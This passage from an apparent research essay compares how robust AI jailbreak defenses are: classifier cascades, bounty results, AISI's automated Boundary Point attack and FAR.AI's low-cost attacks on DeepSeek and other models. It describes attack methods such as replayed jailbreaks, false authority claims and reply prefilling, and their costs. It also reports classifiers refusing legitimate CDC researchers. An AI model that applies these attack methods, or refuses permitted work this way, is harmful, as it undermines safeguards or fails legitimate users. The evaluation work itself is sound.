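Two of these attacks cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of graduate-level science from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. An attacker who gets past the classifiers this way may therefore receive a much worse answer, although the gap between the two results suggests that a better attack would reduce accuracy less.

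The team's remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. Later versions made it cheaper by screening everything with a small model first. In the final version, the first screen is a linear probe on Claude's own activations. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system then decides by the combined score

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

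Paid testers attacked each version. In the table, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. A universal vulnerability gets answers to all eight.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal | Real traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
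| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Testers took an average of 27 hours to find each of the four universal jailbreaks for the first version, and 100 hours to find the one for the exchange classifier. They spent about 1,736 hours on the final version and took 30 hours to find its one high-risk vulnerability.

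The trend is encouraging, but the counts are small. At the first version's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. For universal jailbreaks, the chance of finding none would be about 32%. The versions also guarded different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the payments over time.

The zero counts also depend on who did the testing. Expert testers outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the third version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

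Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that the probe is harder to fool because an attacker can manipulate a model's output much more easily than its internal representations. The attack on JBShield is a counterexample, since it lowered a model's internal harm signal and still got harmful answers. But that attacker had access to the model's weights, which Claude's users don't have. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, so it may respond partly to a request's subject.

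### Who pays for the refusals

Anthropic describes the final version as cutting refusals by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the first version in Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison refused 0.073% of traffic, and the reduction from that version is 32%. The 0.05% comes from a month in which the classifiers scored real conversations without blocking them. The reduction in compute is much clearer, with the final version adding only about 1% to the compute needed to run the model.

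A refusal rate of one in 2,000 matters little to most users, but the refusals aren't spread evenly among them. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control during a hantavirus outbreak. Such a case would barely change the average refusal rate over all traffic.

Sometimes no classifier could decide correctly from the text alone. For Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, Anthropic planned to block hacking techniques that security professionals use every day in authorized tests. Whether such work is legitimate depends on who is doing it and with whose permission, and the company said it would keep blocking these techniques until it had better ways to limit access to trusted users.

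### Hours until the first success

An evaluator can also measure how long an expert, starting from everything already published, takes to find an attack that works. If the defense only stops old attacks, a small adjustment should be enough, whereas a defense that makes new attacks harder to find will keep the expert working for hours or weeks.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has made this kind of measurement for several leading companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two systems released six months apart. An expert needed about 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak that worked on biological misuse requests in the first system, while the second took more than seven hours and required a new attack. AISI attributes the broader progress to added layers of defense, including constitutional classifiers and deliberative alignment, and to faster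 repair of known weaknesses.

The roughly 40-fold increase combines the effect of the public jailbreak no longer working with any increase in the difficulty of finding new attacks. If a new attack on the first system would also have taken seven hours, the first effect would account for the whole increase. To separate the two, an evaluator would have to forbid known attacks on both systems. The seven-hour figure is still informative on its own because it measures how long it took to build an attack for the defended system.

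AISI found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested, and progress was uneven. Some recent systems could be broken with basic public jailbreaks, while others took experts many hours. A system that resisted biological requests was often much easier to break on other subjects. More capable models were hardly more robust, and capability explained only about 10% of the variation.

A long time to first success can also shrink suddenly. In February 2026, AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* described an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's classifiers using only whether each message was blocked. A run cost about $330 and took about 660,000 queries. On unseen biological misuse questions, the attack raised scores for technical detail from 0% to 25.5% of the available points, and to 68% with better prompting. Against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5, a run cost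 about $210 and the answers scored 75.6%.

The $330 excludes most of the work. AISI spent months developing the attack, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. After the first success, each later one takes much less work. AISI withheld some details so that others could not easily skip the development work.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro

Some deployed models fail against existing attacks that haven't been adapted to them. In May 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tested the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro on requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, report that the model blocked every harmful request sent without a jailbreak, but that a public jailbreak written for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, succeeded 100% of the time without any changes.

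Preparing that attack took about 15 minutes. Two others, which relied on false claims of authority and on text inserted at the start of the model's reply, took 45 and 150 minutes to prepare. Each succeeded 99.6% of the time. Across all subjects, success rates ranged from 98% to 100%. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, unlike Claude Opus 4 under the attacks on Anthropic's classifiers.

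DeepSeek-V4-Pro therefore failed even a replay test. It refused every plain harmful request, so it could evidently recognize them, but it complied when harmful requests were disguised in a familiar way. FAR.AI tested the model through DeepSeek's own service. DeepSeek could add a filter there, but it can't fix the copies that other people have downloaded.

### The price of a jailbreak

In July, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared four models by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. The researchers broke known jailbreaks into parts, recombined them automatically and sent several hundred thousand prompts.

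Finding an attack that worked in every subject cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Grok 4.5, $24 was enough to find one for cyberattacks alone. The researchers found no attack that worked in every subject for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker using their tools would need to spend more than $14,000 to find one.

A price like this is more useful than a success rate because it can still differ between models when all of them can be broken. But it applies to one set of tools. FAR.AI held back some attacks and assumed a low-effort attacker. For some models, an expert attacker found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

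Tests of GPT-5.6 show how much results depend on the attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of pre-launch testing, often within hours. AISI's testers had more information than an outsider would, including the exact policy, the safety monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts. OpenAI also fixed the reported weaknesses before the public or FAR.AI could use the released model, though AISI expected to find similar ones if it kept looking.

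People don't always agree on what counts as a breach. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 soon after its release, and that Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak. A partial answer to one question would score nothing on FAR.AI's leaderboard, although it might matter a great deal if the question were dangerous enough.

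### Patches, bans and monitoring

If a jailbreak worked last month and fails today, the model may have become better at recognizing harm. The company may also have blocked that one method, closed the attacker's account or started monitoring the account more closely. Someone outside the company usually sees only that the attack has stopped working.

OpenAI used over 700,000 processor hours to search for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. The best universal jailbreak it found barely reduced the model's performance. With safeguards off, the model solved 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. An attacker using the jailbreak completed 10.0% of the tasks when the safeguards were on, and the rate fell to zero after OpenAI added further protections.

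If D is the defense before the patch and D′ the defense after it, that zero is ASR(M+D′, A(M+D)), the success rate of an old attack replayed against the patched system. The patch was worth making, but the zero doesn't measure how long it would take to find the next jailbreak.

The same problem affects comparisons between generations of models. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 jailbreaks known to the bounty company 0DIN worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The Fable 5 count is a minimum because Anthropic suspended access during the test. Better recognition of harm or a series of patches for known attacks could produce this decline.

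OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's safety overview describes a replay of jailbreaks from earlier testing and new rounds of automated attacks. The new rounds are more informative because only they could reveal weaknesses that OpenAI hadn't already had a chance to fix.

Account monitoring complicates the measurement further. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests from users its systems have flagged as high risk. An attacker's early failures can therefore make Astra more likely to refuse later attempts, and two people who send the same message may get different results.

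Account bans could stop some attacks that the classifiers can't. AISI developed its automated attack on accounts exempt from bans. If half of its 660,000 queries to Anthropic's classifiers were flagged, and a company closed each account after 100 flags, an attacker without that exemption would need 3,300 accounts. AISI recommends this kind of defense, which looks for suspicious patterns across many messages, because improving a classifier that judges one message at a time may not be enough.

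Field tests that switch off the other protections are the most useful for finding out whether the classifiers themselves recognize harm. Anthropic left its classifiers unchanged throughout the 2025 demo, and AISI's exemption removed the effect of bans. A company could go further by starting three comparable groups of attackers with the same model and classifiers, then using bans for one group, patches for another and neither for the third. Comparing the time to first success in each group would show how much protection bans and patches each add.
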